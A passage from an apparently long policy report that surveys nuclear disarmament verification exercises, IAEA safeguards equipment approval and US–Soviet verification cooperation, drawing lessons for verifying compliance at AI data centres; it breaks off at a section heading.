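Belgium provided plutonium for testing detectors. In September 2019, ten teams brought gamma-ray and neutron detectors to the country's nuclear research centre in Mol to measure mixed-oxide reactor fuel, which contains uranium and plutonium. According to *Results of the SCK CEN exercise for disarmament verification* (2021), plutonium made up as much as 14% of the fuel's weight, and up to 93% of that plutonium was plutonium-239, about the share found in weapons-grade material. The centre knew exactly what the fuel contained, so the teams could check the accuracy of their measurements. They could also choose how much fuel to measure and whether to shield it.

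One of the methods was neutron coincidence counting. Some plutonium nuclei, mainly those of plutonium-240, split on their own and release several neutrons at almost the same time. Researchers use a detector to pick out these bursts and estimate how much plutonium is present. *Neutron coincidence counters for disarmament verification* reported that its estimates using this method were too low by 15% on average.

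An error like that could make a pass-or-fail device give the wrong result. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a treaty required each container to hold at least 4 kilograms of plutonium. With that error, the detector would measure 4.5 kilograms as about 3.8 and wrongly fail the container. Engineers could calibrate the detector to correct the error, but the correction might depend on the object's shape and shielding, which the owner of a real warhead would want to keep secret.

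In September 2023, Belgium held a second campaign that was closer to an inspection. Ten teams measured items without knowing what was inside. The items contained radioactive sources, including plutonium and uranium-235, and different kinds of shielding. The teams had to answer questions such as whether an item was free of nuclear material and whether it belonged to the same class as a reference item, according to *Results of the BeCamp2 measurement campaign* (2025). They could also fire neutrons at an item and measure the response, which is useful for uranium-235 because it emits few neutrons on its own.

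Switzerland hosted a test in March 2023 in which inspectors at Menzingen tried to confirm that a site held no nuclear weapons, as they might under an agreement to keep warheads away from missiles and aircraft. The measurements showed that an empty container held no nuclear material or significant shielding, and detected an anomaly in a container of depleted uranium, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. The organisers also bought satellite images taken at different times on the same day to see whether these could help inspectors monitor a lockdown of the site. Checking that weapons are absent is less risky for an honest host, which has no warhead there whose secrets the detector could reveal.

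### The four-country Quad

Norway and Sweden have also worked with the United States and the United Kingdom since 2015 in a partnership called the Quad. After two years of preparation, the four countries held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS in October 2017 at RAF Honington, an English air base that once stored nuclear weapons. They used cases and containers from the WE177, a retired British nuclear bomb. Plant describes it as the first time the United States had joined non-nuclear-weapon states in this kind of research.

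The exercise covered the period between removing warheads from deployment and delivering them for dismantlement. The inspectors followed warheads through storage and transport, and compared them with others staying in service. They also tested ways to confirm that the host had declared everything at the site, according to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018). Plant thinks this was more politically significant than the earlier British–Norwegian exercises, because governments are more likely to agree to withdraw warheads soon than to dismantle them under inspection.

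The multinational inspection body succeeded within the exercise, according to *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) by Benz, Allen and colleagues, who took part in the Quad's work. But by late 2019 the partners had not published a detailed account like those Britain and Norway had issued. The organisers of the 2022 NuDiVe exercise later published their procedures, both teams' reports and the evaluators' criticisms. An AI project should agree on that level of openness before testing begins, because governments may be reluctant to publish a failure afterwards.

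Plant doubted that the Quad would repeat such an expensive exercise, but it held another in 2024, with about 40 participants, at a disused facility at Sandia. According to Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024), this exercise added continuous monitoring to make sure that nobody was secretly making or maintaining weapons. Continuous monitoring is more relevant to AI than a single inspection, since a forbidden training run can start at a data centre the day after the inspectors leave.

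Norway and Sweden had more influence over how the Quad used its equipment than over the equipment itself. Sandia, for example, designed the monitor used in the Quad's test at the American Y-12 weapons plant. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) explains that the monitor digitally signs and numbers each message, so a missing message leaves a gap in the sequence. If someone tampers with the case, the device destroys its signing key.

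### What the partnerships produced

In 2014 only a handful of countries knew much about verifying nuclear disarmament. Ten years later, Hinderstein cited dozens of experts from 30 countries and more than 60 papers. The United States and Switzerland add that the IPNDV has assessed and tested many technologies, as well as managed-access procedures for protecting secrets. Future inspectors would need all of this, but some participants at Jülich were inexperienced, which suggests that knowledge spreads slowly beyond a small group of specialists.

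The partners have not produced a warhead detector that a host would certify for use on its weapons and an inspector would trust. The Belgian campaigns tested how well instruments could measure nuclear material, which is only part of developing such a detector. The electronic seal at Jülich came from the IAEA's regular work, and the template detector came from an American weapons laboratory. The teams learned a lot about using this equipment, but they did not design it together from the start, as Britain and Norway had done with theirs.

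The research has not led to a treaty either. The IPNDV cannot make its nuclear-armed members accept inspections, and at its tenth anniversary Hinderstein said that major agreements with Russia and China were probably not achievable in the near term.

### A proposed expert group at the United Nations

Brazil and Norway want to bring some of this work into the United Nations by creating a permanent body for technical knowledge about disarmament verification, called the Group of Scientific and Technical Experts. The group would review existing research, look for gaps in the technology and help developing countries take part. It could study every stage of disarmament, from a state's first declaration to the conversion of its weapons factories, but it would not negotiate treaties or issue binding decisions.

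In resolution 79/240, the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on the idea and report back in late 2025. VERTIC's bulletin *Trust & Verify* reported in July 2025 that governments had discussed it at informal meetings that spring. One suggestion was a panel of about 25 experts from countries with and without nuclear weapons, acting in a personal capacity. Several participants suggested learning from the scientists' group that helped prepare the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. They did not want the new group to write a standard verification plan, because any real plan would depend on the treaty. Britain and Norway had reached the same conclusion from their own work.

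Russia and China might find it easier to join a UN group than a partnership led by the US State Department, but any government could also slow it down more easily. Experts who formally act in a personal capacity may still need their government's permission to discuss weapons, and a group that depends on broad agreement may avoid the hardest questions.

### Could countries without frontier AI companies help?

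The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applied the same reasoning to AI in *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026. A country with leading AI companies might inspect them leniently or use inspections to spy on their competitors. The institute thinks Australia has fewer conflicts of interest because it has no such companies. It recommends that the government's nuclear safeguards office and its new AI Safety Institute jointly plan an Australian research programme on AI verification. Neither body currently has a mandate for this work.

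Australia also has places to test the equipment, with 160 data centres and another 90 in development. The government could support voluntary trials in which operators install monitoring equipment and give researchers access. One of the first experiments might test whether patterns of electricity use reveal that a data centre is training a model. This would be worth testing at scale, given the limits that Kimpson and colleagues found in power readings.

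Belgium has no warheads, but it had plutonium similar enough to warhead plutonium to test detectors properly. Australian researchers could likewise test network taps on commercial AI chips running an open-weight model. They could also find out how often the equipment breaks down and whether repair crews follow the rules.

The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing is unlikely to accept Australia as a neutral inspector because of its alliance with the United States, and suggests that Australia contribute to a multinational body instead. Australia also shares intelligence with Washington through the Five Eyes network, so China would have reason to fear that an Australian inspector's findings would reach American agencies. The agreement between Australia's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic to work together on safety evaluations might add to that suspicion. China might more readily accept Switzerland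 or Brazil, which both have experience from the IPNDV.

A country with no frontier AI company can still be tempted to steal. A country that is far behind might gain the most from a stolen model, because it could run the finished weights without knowing how to train them. The Lowy Institute's reasoning that Australia has no advanced programme that a rival's secrets could improve therefore does not rule out a motive for theft. Inspectors from such countries would need the same restrictions as inspectors from a rival power.

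Limited hardware is another weakness, because small pilots cannot replace tests in a frontier data centre. The companies that own the largest clusters are mostly American or Chinese, and American export controls cover the most advanced chips. A smaller country's research programme could therefore depend on one of the governments it hoped to help inspect. It could begin with hardware it already owns, but it would eventually need the American and Chinese governments to cooperate so that it could test the equipment in frontier data centres.

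The institute's main precedent is the nuclear test ban treaty, which Australia helped save and monitor but could not make binding on the major powers. In 1996, after a single state blocked the treaty in negotiations that required consensus, Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. The treaty still has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

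A few countries without leading AI developers have more leverage over AI than Australia does. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The Dutch and South Korean governments could try to make sales conditional on inspections. However, a government that did this would be taking sides in the dispute, and whichever power lost access would have less reason to trust that government's inspectors.

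## How does shared research become equipment that inspectors use?

The disarmament partnerships have tested many detectors but have no inspectors waiting to use them. The IAEA has inspectors, whose checks on nuclear material are known as safeguards. They choose from more than a hundred types of equipment and usually take three to five hand-held instruments to an inspection, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Equipment*. The agency therefore has to decide which instruments it needs, whether inspectors can rely on a new one, and who will repair it. The European Commission has a similar arrangement within the EU, with Euratom as the inspectorate and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) as the laboratory.

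### From a request to routine use

The IAEA starts by describing what it wants to be able to do. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top priorities that need outside support. One is to track casks of nuclear material in transit without sending an inspector along. The list doesn't specify a method, so one laboratory could propose an electronic seal and another a satellite tracker. Managers rank the requests by criteria such as urgency and whether the benefit justifies the cost. A separate plan, which is updated every two years and was 212 pages long in its 2022–2023 edition, breaks the requests down into practical tasks.

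The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but new equipment depends heavily on voluntary help. Most of this help comes through member state support programmes, in which a government offers money, experts, research, equipment or access to its nuclear sites. In the year to June 2025, 23 states and the European Commission supported 281 tasks in 28 technical areas, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). One result was a partly autonomous robot that checks underwater spent fuel by the faint light the fuel gives off. Sweden and Finland supported the tests, Australia's programme contributed software, and the agency authorised the robot for use.

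The United States, Russia and China each have a support programme that deals with the IAEA, so these rivals can help the same agency without opening their laboratories to one another.

The value of this support in euros is hard to judge because the IAEA reports it by number of tasks and much of it is not cash. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* gives a total regular budget of €442.1 million, but that covers all the agency's work, including nuclear safety and development projects. Cash donations are less predictable, and the IAEA's accounts show that they fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4%, across the whole agency in 2024.

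Once a laboratory has a working prototype, the IAEA checks whether it meets the specification, keeps working, survives transport and suits inspectors in a real plant. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes this as a series of stages ending in full approval for routine use. Specialists also carry out a vulnerability assessment, looking for ways to defeat the instrument. Some approvals cover only particular sites. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning software for reviewing surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

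Inspectors then have to learn to use the equipment. The JRC develops seals, cameras and laser systems at its Advanced Safeguards Measurement, Monitoring, and Modelling Laboratory and also trains inspectors there. The IAEA ran 78 training sessions for its safeguards staff in the year to June 2025, including 34 outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities in member states. Similar training could have helped the inexperienced teams at Jülich.

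The agency has to keep maintaining and replacing equipment after inspectors start using it. In June 2025 its register listed about 55,600 items in use at its own sites and in 59 states. They had cost more than €259 million, or roughly €4,700 each on average, although the register includes computers and software as well as radiation detectors. The agency's surveillance systems, electronic seals and other monitoring equipment failed less than once in every thousand uses. The agency has nearly finished replacing an ageing generation of cameras, but from the late 2020s it expects to need more money for replacements than it has received in the past.

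### Following a laser curtain

The laser curtain, one of the JRC's newer instruments, began with a problem in Germany, which was closing its nuclear power stations and expected to move all their spent fuel into dry stores by 2027. The stores would then hold more than 1,000 casks, most of which would hardly move for decades. Inspectors had to regularly check and replace two seals on each cask. The casks stand close together, so this work was slow and exposed inspectors and plant staff to radiation. As Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking*, the IAEA and Euratom wanted to watch the whole storage hall instead.

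The JRC already had some experience with the idea. *Using Laser Scanners as Smart Sensors to Detect and Categorize Entry/Exit Events* (Richir, Dransart and Buchet, 2017) describes two laser scanners that the JRC and Euratom had installed above the door of a plutonium store, as part of a system that let the operator enter without an inspector present. The JRC had also built an unattended instrument to weigh, identify and measure plutonium containers before they went into storage (Richir, Dechamp and colleagues, 2015). It replaced several separate checks.

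A laser scanner measures distance by timing a pulse of light. If the pulse returns after a time t, the distance is

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the return journey. An object 30 metres away sends the pulse back after about 200 billionths of a second. The scanner in the German trial was accurate to 3 centimetres, which corresponds to a timing error of about 0.2 billionths of a second. It had 32 lasers and could scan its surroundings up to 20 times a second.

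A computer at the store combines the measurements from several scanners into a three-dimensional picture and divides the hall into zones. A zone can be as small as the parking space for one cask, with another zone above it for the crane. If anything larger than a set size enters a zone, the system records the time and place and can switch on a camera. Inspectors compare these events with what the operator declared. If the operator said a crane would move one cask to a certain space on Tuesday, the record should show only that movement.

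In 2019 JRC engineers proposed a version with scanners that each measured in a single plane. The following year, inspectors from Brazil and Argentina's joint nuclear agency and the Argentine regulator reported on tests for a dry store at the Atucha I power station (Moreira, Bonino and colleagues, *Laser Curtain for Containment (LCCT) advance technology*, 2020). By 2021 the JRC had switched to a commercial three-dimensional scanner, which reduced the number of units needed. The engineers put it in a tamper-proof housing used for the agency's surveillance cameras, so it could also use the cameras' existing mountings.

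The JRC planned to begin a field trial at Gundremmingen in Bavaria in September 2021. Four scanners would cover one storage hall and the entrance, and full use would require two more for the second hall. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had completed field testing at one German storage site, and five facilities in four states had laser curtains. Engineers were already designing a third version with new hardware and software.

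The developers needed about five years to get from the 2019 proposal to five facilities, even though they could buy the scanner, reuse the housing and test the system in buildings where little moved. Sequeira and colleagues do not give a price, so it is hard to say how much the curtain saves compared with checking seals by hand.

Another JRC instrument has taken longer. It identifies a container by the shape of its weld, much as the inspectors in Norway identified a seal by its pattern of glitter. An early JRC paper, *Containment Verification Using 3D Laser Technology*, proposed making a laser map of a container's whole surface and a more detailed one of its welds, so that an inspector could later scan the container again and look for differences. By 2014 the JRC had a portable reader that recognised welds with almost 100% accuracy in tests on hundreds of them. *The European Commission Cooperative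 Support Programme* (Gonçalves, Abousahl and colleagues, 2014) included it among six JRC instruments approved for IAEA use. Ten years later, inspectors used the system on spent fuel casks in Canada, but the agency was still testing it at a store in Romania, so approval evidently did not make it ready for every site.

The following dates and numbers come from Gonçalves and colleagues, Sequeira and colleagues, and the IAEA.

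| JRC instrument | What it does | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3D laser range finder | Maps a plant so that inspectors can spot changes between visits | Introduced in 2003 |
| Laser item identification system | Recognises uranium containers by tiny features of their surface | Approved in 2012 |
| Ultrasonic seal | Has an internal pattern that inspectors read with sound, and breaks when someone removes it | About 900 installed by 2014, in countries including Canada, Pakistan and Romania |
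| Ultrasonic optical sealing bolt | Adds a constantly monitored optical fibre to the ultrasonic seal | Authorised in September 2014, with first use planned in Lithuania that year |
| Weld mapping system | Recognises a container by its weld | On the approved list in 2014, used in Canada in 2024 |
| Laser curtain | Detects movement around stored casks | Proposed in 2019, at five facilities by the end of 2024 |

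The range finder has the most obvious use in a data centre. An inspector could scan the server halls on each visit and use software to detect a new cable duct or a rack that had moved. The scan could help confirm the declared layout, which most of the AI proposals rely on, but it would not show what was inside a closed cabinet or what the chips were computing.

The European Commission's support programme has been running since May 1981 and had taken on 132 tasks by 2014. About 30% were done jointly or in close collaboration with other countries' programmes. Few AI research grants last long enough to cover both an instrument's development and ten years of repairs.

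### Sharing a device with a partner you do not trust

Euratom conducts about 60% of its inspections jointly with the IAEA, and the two share the cost of verification equipment. Separate sets of detectors would cost more, take up more space and expose more technicians to radiation. The standard safeguards agreement also requires the IAEA to make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

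But each body has to reach its own conclusion. If Euratom could alter a shared detector without the IAEA noticing, the agency's conclusion would depend on trusting Euratom. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), by Tolk of Sandia and Zendel of the IAEA, sets out how the agency deals with this risk when it shares equipment with states, plant operators or regional bodies such as Euratom.

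The agency's head of safeguards has to approve each arrangement. Specialists also do a vulnerability analysis beyond the one for the instrument itself, because sharing creates new opportunities to cheat. An inspector can watch a detector during a visit, but if it stays in the plant, the operator can reach it for the rest of the year.

For these analyses, the agency assumes an opponent with the resources of a state. The opponent knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, and can probably get a copy to practise on. It may know of unpublished software flaws, and it can make a perfect replica of any casing it damages. It can also place radioactive sources or shielding near the detector to distort a measurement. People proposing AI verification hardware could adopt most of this description unchanged.

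The shared device goes inside an enclosure that reveals any tampering, under IAEA seals or seals that both parties use. The partner cannot open the enclosure unless someone from the IAEA is there, even if the device breaks down. The IAEA also has to approve and install every software update. The device cryptographically signs its data before they leave the enclosure, so the agency can tell which sensor recorded them, when, and whether anyone has changed them since.

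The agency also controls when its partner sees the results. Suppose a container holds 100 kilograms of uranium and the detector reads 99 because of a small error. An operator who saw the reading first could declare 99 kilograms and keep the other kilogram. The IAEA therefore waits for the operator's declaration before sharing the measurement. In Cankaya's scheme for AI, the host similarly must commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspector will check.

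Even the timing of a measurement can help a partner cheat. If a motion sensor switches on a camera and the partner can detect the signal between them, the partner can find out how much movement the sensor ignores. Tolk and Zendel say the signal has to be disguised.

These rules mainly protect the IAEA, but Euratom has ways to protect itself too. Euratom can tell from a seal that both bodies use whether the IAEA has opened the enclosure. It can also check software before accepting it. When the IAEA was writing new software for COMPUCEA, an instrument that measures uranium at European fuel plants during joint inspections, the plan was for the JRC and Euratom to validate the program before it went into either body's machines. The IAEA and the Commission also jointly developed IRAP, a software package that brings data from different instruments into one place for review. The IAEA authorised its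 use at more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025.

Sometimes the instrument belongs to the plant operator, and inspectors want only a reliable copy of its data. Engineers tested a device that provides one at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel site. It splits the signal as close to the sensor as possible and gives inspectors an authenticated, byte-for-byte copy without disturbing the operator's equipment. The device works much like a network tap, although a nuclear sensor produces far less data than a cable in a data centre carries.

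Partners often find the restrictions insulting. According to Tolk and Zendel, they ask the IAEA, "Why don't you trust us?" But the trust they want would often let them change the equipment or the data. IAEA staff have to treat the partner as a potential adversary unless the agency's director general orders otherwise. This is better practice than at the 2009 exercise in Norway, where the inspectors counted their hosts' helpfulness as evidence.

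The arrangement is easier than one between the United States and China would be, for two reasons. First, the IAEA makes the final decision on who may open the device and what software it runs, whereas neither country would give the other that control. Second, the inspectors can see the measurements, because a laser curtain or a uranium detector does not need an information barrier. The joint-use rules therefore show how to authenticate a shared device, but not how to authenticate one while it handles the host's most valuable secrets.

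### What AI lacks

AI has no inspectorate, so nobody can tell engineers how accurate a power meter has to be or how many false alarms are acceptable. Lucid had to set its own accuracy target. An inspectorate would start from the violation it wanted to catch and work out the accuracy it needed, as the IAEA does when it sets performance targets for detecting each step a state might take towards a bomb.

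Without an inspectorate, there is also less to check. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One of these tools is the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility has to submit. The equivalent for a data centre would be a confidential list of chips, memory, networking equipment and other hardware. Krawec rated its feasibility as low for now because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. A public database of news, research papers and shipping records was rated high because independent researchers could build one without permission.

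Inspectors need declarations like these to compare with their instruments' readings, and the EU already collects them for nuclear sites. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) includes standard questionnaires about an installation's layout, its material and how that material moves. Researchers could now draft an equivalent for data centres, covering cable routes, chip numbers and repairs, and try it with companies that volunteer.

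The slow pace of this process is another difficulty, because a new generation of AI chips appears about every two years. The laser curtain's five years would span two or three generations, and the decade between the weld reader's approval and its recent use in Canada would span five. Delay matters less for spent fuel because the casks will stay where they are for decades, but a data centre may have replaced much of its equipment by the time an approval committee finishes reviewing the first design.

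Safeguards also rest on legal rights that AI inspectors would not have. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA, and 144 of these also had an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. Equipment does not help where those rights are missing. Thirteen states still had an old type of agreement, meant for countries with little nuclear material, that suspends the agency's right to carry out checks. The IAEA says it can no longer draw safeguards conclusions about those states.

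A legal right to inspect is not always enough either. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, said in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) that the agency had been unable to draw a conclusion about previously declared material at key sites in Iran, including its highly enriched uranium. Decades of equipment development could not make up for the lack of verification there. This fits the sceptics' argument that politics comes first, but the agency had trained staff and approved instruments ready for the states that let it in.

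### Who could be the first user?

AI companies could buy the equipment soonest, since some already want proof of which model version is running and they wouldn't have to wait for a treaty. However, a company worried about a dishonest employee might accept protection that a foreign intelligence agency could defeat, and it would have little reason to pay for stronger protection.

The European Commission is unusual in that it employs nuclear inspectors, runs the laboratory that develops their instruments, and is responsible for enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It could lend its methods and some of its engineers to AI verification, but its inspectors' right of entry would not carry over, because Euratom's powers concern nuclear material.

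A national AI institute is probably the best first user. It could write the requirements, buy a few devices and install them in a publicly funded computing centre, where the government can set conditions for access. IFP's proposed American consortium, with its pilot data centre, could do this if the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation acted as a customer as well as an organiser. Britain's AI Security Institute could also do this. China would not see either as a neutral inspector. But if a Chinese institute bought equipment to the same published requirements, each country could train staff and build up a record of failures before the two had to agree on a joint inspectorate.

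The institute would need money for more than prototypes. If a system had 1,000 taps, each used once a day, even the IAEA's failure rate of less than one in a thousand could mean nearly one failure a day. Somebody would have to keep spares, investigate each fault and decide whether it was an accident.

### Approving equipment faster

Approving a device for limited uses first is the easiest way to save time. Tolk and Zendel write that the IAEA can use data from an operator's untrusted equipment as additional information, to check for consistency with other evidence. If equipment falls short of the joint-use rules, the parties can agree on extra safeguards case by case. An AI institute could do the same with a new power meter. At first, inspectors would use its readings only to raise questions. Once outside specialists had tried to defeat the meter, the institute could rely on it to support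 a finding that a data centre had complied.

Engineers could also reuse parts that have already been approved. The JRC put its scanner in an existing camera housing instead of designing a new one. AI researchers could get a sealed case, a signing circuit and a one-way link approved separately, then combine them with different sensors. They would still have to test each combination, since two sound parts can be connected badly, but not repeat all the earlier work.

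Approval is most worthwhile for parts that will outlast a generation of chips. A splitter and tap on a data centre's external cables depend less on the chips inside than a processor mounted beside each chip does, so replacing the chips might require new re-execution software but not a new tap. A device built around a particular chip would have to be approved in about six months to be available for three-quarters of that chip's two years as the latest model. It would still be useful for as long as data centres kept the chip.

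Updates need their own rules. Under the joint-use rules, the IAEA approves and installs every patch. This is manageable for a sensor in a fuel store, but a similar rule could leave an AI verification device with a known security flaw while the two sides argue over a patch. The two sides could agree in advance which changes need a full review, which need only a comparison of the old and new code, and how long each side has to object. For an urgent flaw, they might take the device out of service and rely on other evidence until they agree on a fix.

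Authentication work has to begin at the design stage. Tolk and Zendel found that adding authentication later was expensive and sometimes impossible, and they wanted the IAEA involved as early as possible. For AI hardware, the future user should take part before engineers choose the circuit board, and the people trying to break the device should see the plans as well as the finished product. An institute that waited for companies to offer complete systems could save some early work but then have to reject all of them.

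## Does cooperation between allies carry over to rivals?

The United States and the Soviet Union began working together on verification while each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites their work on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and missile data exchanges as an example for Washington and Beijing, though not an exact parallel. The two countries measured each other's nuclear tests and put instruments at each other's factories. They also spent years working on information barriers for material from warheads, but no inspector ever used one.

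### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons of TNT. The US Senate did not approve it for 16 years, largely because American officials doubted they could tell whether a Soviet test had exceeded the limit.

A distant seismometer can record how much an explosion shakes the ground, but converting that into a yield requires knowing about the rock. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the shaking than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A formula based on Nevada tests therefore overestimated the yields of Soviet tests and made some legal ones look like violations. The Reagan administration said seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a test of 150 kilotons might register as anything from 75 to 300.

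The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and pulses sent down the cable reflect from the crushed end, so their return time shows how far the shock has travelled. American scientists approximated this early stage with the formula

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

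Here R is the distance in metres, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time in milliseconds. One millisecond after the explosion, the shock has travelled about 14.6 metres from a 125-kiloton bomb and about 15.1 metres from a 150-kiloton bomb, so the engineers have to know the cable's position very precisely. The US government said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, which would narrow the range for a 150-kiloton test to between 115 and 195 kilotons. But the method put foreign engineers next to a live nuclear weapon, and the Soviet government preferred seismology.

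In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test called Kearsarge in Nevada on August 17, and American scientists measured a Soviet test called Shagan in Kazakhstan on September 14. The hosts planned each explosion to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The visitors brought their own instruments and ran cables down both the bomb's shaft and a second hole nearby. The hosts also made their own measurements, and both countries recorded the explosions on seismometers. The two countries told each other the yields of five earlier tests at each site, which seismologists could use to correct for the rock's effect on their readings.

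The cable method worked at both sites, and the seismic estimates broadly agreed with it. This gave each government some support for the method it preferred, and the protocol they signed in June 1990 used both. If one country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure it with cables and record it at three seismic stations on the testing country's territory. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, and it took effect that December. Soviet and later Russian specialists used the new rights in Nevada, but the Americans never used theirs on a Soviet test because the Soviet Union had carried out its last one in October.

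The protocol also dealt with the suspicion that the visitors' equipment might be used to spy or cheat. The visitors had to bring two identical sets of recording equipment, and the hosts chose which set the visitors would use and kept the other to examine. The hosts could also fit a device to block signals that were unrelated to the yield and might reveal something about the weapon. Britain and Norway later used a similar random selection for their detector's modules.

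The experiment is often cited, correctly, as a success for joint research. Each country trusted its own instrument and let the other inspect a copy. The two did not design a shared instrument, but they worked out together where the cables would go, what the instruments could record and who would be in the room. In that respect the experiment resembles Cankaya's proposal for AI more than the British–Norwegian project.

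Outside scientists went further in July 1989. With the Soviet government's permission, an American team held a radiation detector against a launch tube on the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and recorded gamma rays from a real warhead inside. Cliff and colleagues call these experiments "taboo-breaking". The detector clearly identified uranium and plutonium, but it also collected a full spectrum, the kind of data an information barrier is meant to hide.

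### Did Washington and Moscow ever trust the same electronics?

Cankaya argues for separate electronics partly on the grounds that nuclear researchers failed to build devices that both sides could trust. That claim is too broad as a general statement about American and Soviet equipment.

The United States and the Soviet Union made an early attempt at joint verification during talks on a complete test ban in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union agreed in principle to host ten sealed seismic stations. The United States needed to know that nobody had altered the data, and the Soviet Union needed to see that the stations sent nothing else. Engineers at Sandia could meet both needs with a digital signature, because the host can read a signed message but cannot forge one. Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, then realised that the signature itself could carry hidden information, because some methods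 allow several valid signatures for the same message and the choice among them can be a code. The talks lapsed in 1980 before anyone had to solve this problem at a working station, but Cankaya's double-checked links for AI data centres address the same risk of hidden messages.

Inspectors did use electronic equipment under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a similar-looking stage. So American inspectors lived outside the plant at Votkinsk where the Soviet Union assembled the SS-25, and used an X-ray machine called CargoScan to look at part of a missile inside its canister. In return, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. In March 1990, after an argument over how the machine would operate, the Soviet authorities sent out several missiles without letting the Americans scan them. The two governments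 settled the argument, and the scans went ahead.

The United States and Russia had a joint commission for disputes under the INF Treaty, but it could not resolve the accusations that led to the treaty's collapse in 2019. VCDNP concludes that governments should use these bodies early and, where possible, in private, because they tend to hold to an accusation once they have made it public. Disagreements over what an AI monitoring device may record would need a similar body.

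Russia later accepted American instruments inside its own plants for more than a decade. Under a 1993 deal, it diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons and sold the result to the United States as reactor fuel. Starting in 1999, American equipment on the pipes at the Russian plants continuously measured how much uranium was flowing and how enriched it was, even when no Americans were there. Russian specialists had to approve the equipment, and Russian monitors could visit American plants to check that the uranium became fuel. The arrangement lasted until the final delivery in 2013.

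This is the best evidence that rivals can rely on the same working electronics, but the arrangement had advantages that a warhead inspection would lack. The uranium no longer had the form of a weapon part, so both sides could see the measurements, and an American who doubted a reading could compare it with others. Russia also earned money from every shipment, which gave it a reason to keep the monitors running.

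Cankaya's claim is much stronger when limited to information barriers. Washington and Moscow agreed on devices for checking a simple fact about something each was willing to let the other measure. They never put into service an information barrier, which measures a secret object, hides the data and shows the inspector only a coloured light that he or she has to trust.

### The Trilateral Initiative

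Rivals came closest to such cooperation in the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia, the United States and the IAEA began in September 1996. After the Cold War, both countries had more plutonium and uranium than their arsenals needed. The IAEA was meant to check material they had declared surplus and make sure it never went back into weapons. Ordinary IAEA inspections, which measure the quantity and composition of material as exactly as possible, would have revealed secrets about warhead design. Waiting for the two countries to melt down the warhead parts would have delayed inspections for years.

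The three partners therefore chose to check a few attributes, each against a threshold. For plutonium, a device would confirm that the metal was present, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and that the mass was above an agreed minimum. It would keep everything else behind an information barrier.

American and Russian weapons laboratories each built equipment of this kind. In August 2000, Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a system that measured an actual American weapon component in a sealed container. The system checked six attributes, including the plutonium's age and symmetry, and displayed only whether the component had passed. The demonstration mattered because the Americans were willing to use the device on a real secret with Russian specialists present. It did not show whether the Russians would have relied on the device in an inspection, since the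 Americans had built and owned it and had supplied the component.

The weapons laboratory at Sarov built the main Russian device, AVNG, with American support. It used neutron and gamma detectors and had two modes. In the open mode, it measured unclassified plutonium and displayed all its data, so that a visitor could see whether it was working properly. In the secure mode, it displayed only red and green lights. This was a sensible way to give the inspector some evidence about the electronics, but a sabotaged device could work correctly in the open mode and give false results in the secure one, so an inspector would still have to authenticate the circuits and the program.

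In September 2002 the three partners declared the working group's task complete. The group had drafted a model legal agreement and designed the equipment, but neither government signed an agreement or submitted any material for inspection. They had not decided which material to include, how long the inspections would last or who would pay for them.

Politics explains most of this. Both countries had changed presidents since the project began, and neither new president made it a priority. Cliff and colleagues point out that the two countries' 2002 treaty on strategic weapons contained no verification provisions, whereas their 1991 and 2010 treaties contained many. A government willing to forgo inspections of deployed weapons was unlikely to insist on inspections of surplus plutonium.

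The equipment was not ready in 2002 either. The Sarov laboratory demonstrated AVNG to an American and Russian audience in June 2009, almost seven years after the initiative ended. The device could measure plutonium samples of several kilograms in both modes, but no inspector adopted it. If the two presidents had wanted inspections in 2002, they would have had to wait for the equipment or accept a cruder method. The episode therefore supports the sceptics' explanation of why the work stopped and Cankaya's view of how hard the device was to finish.

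### Laboratory exchanges and how they stopped

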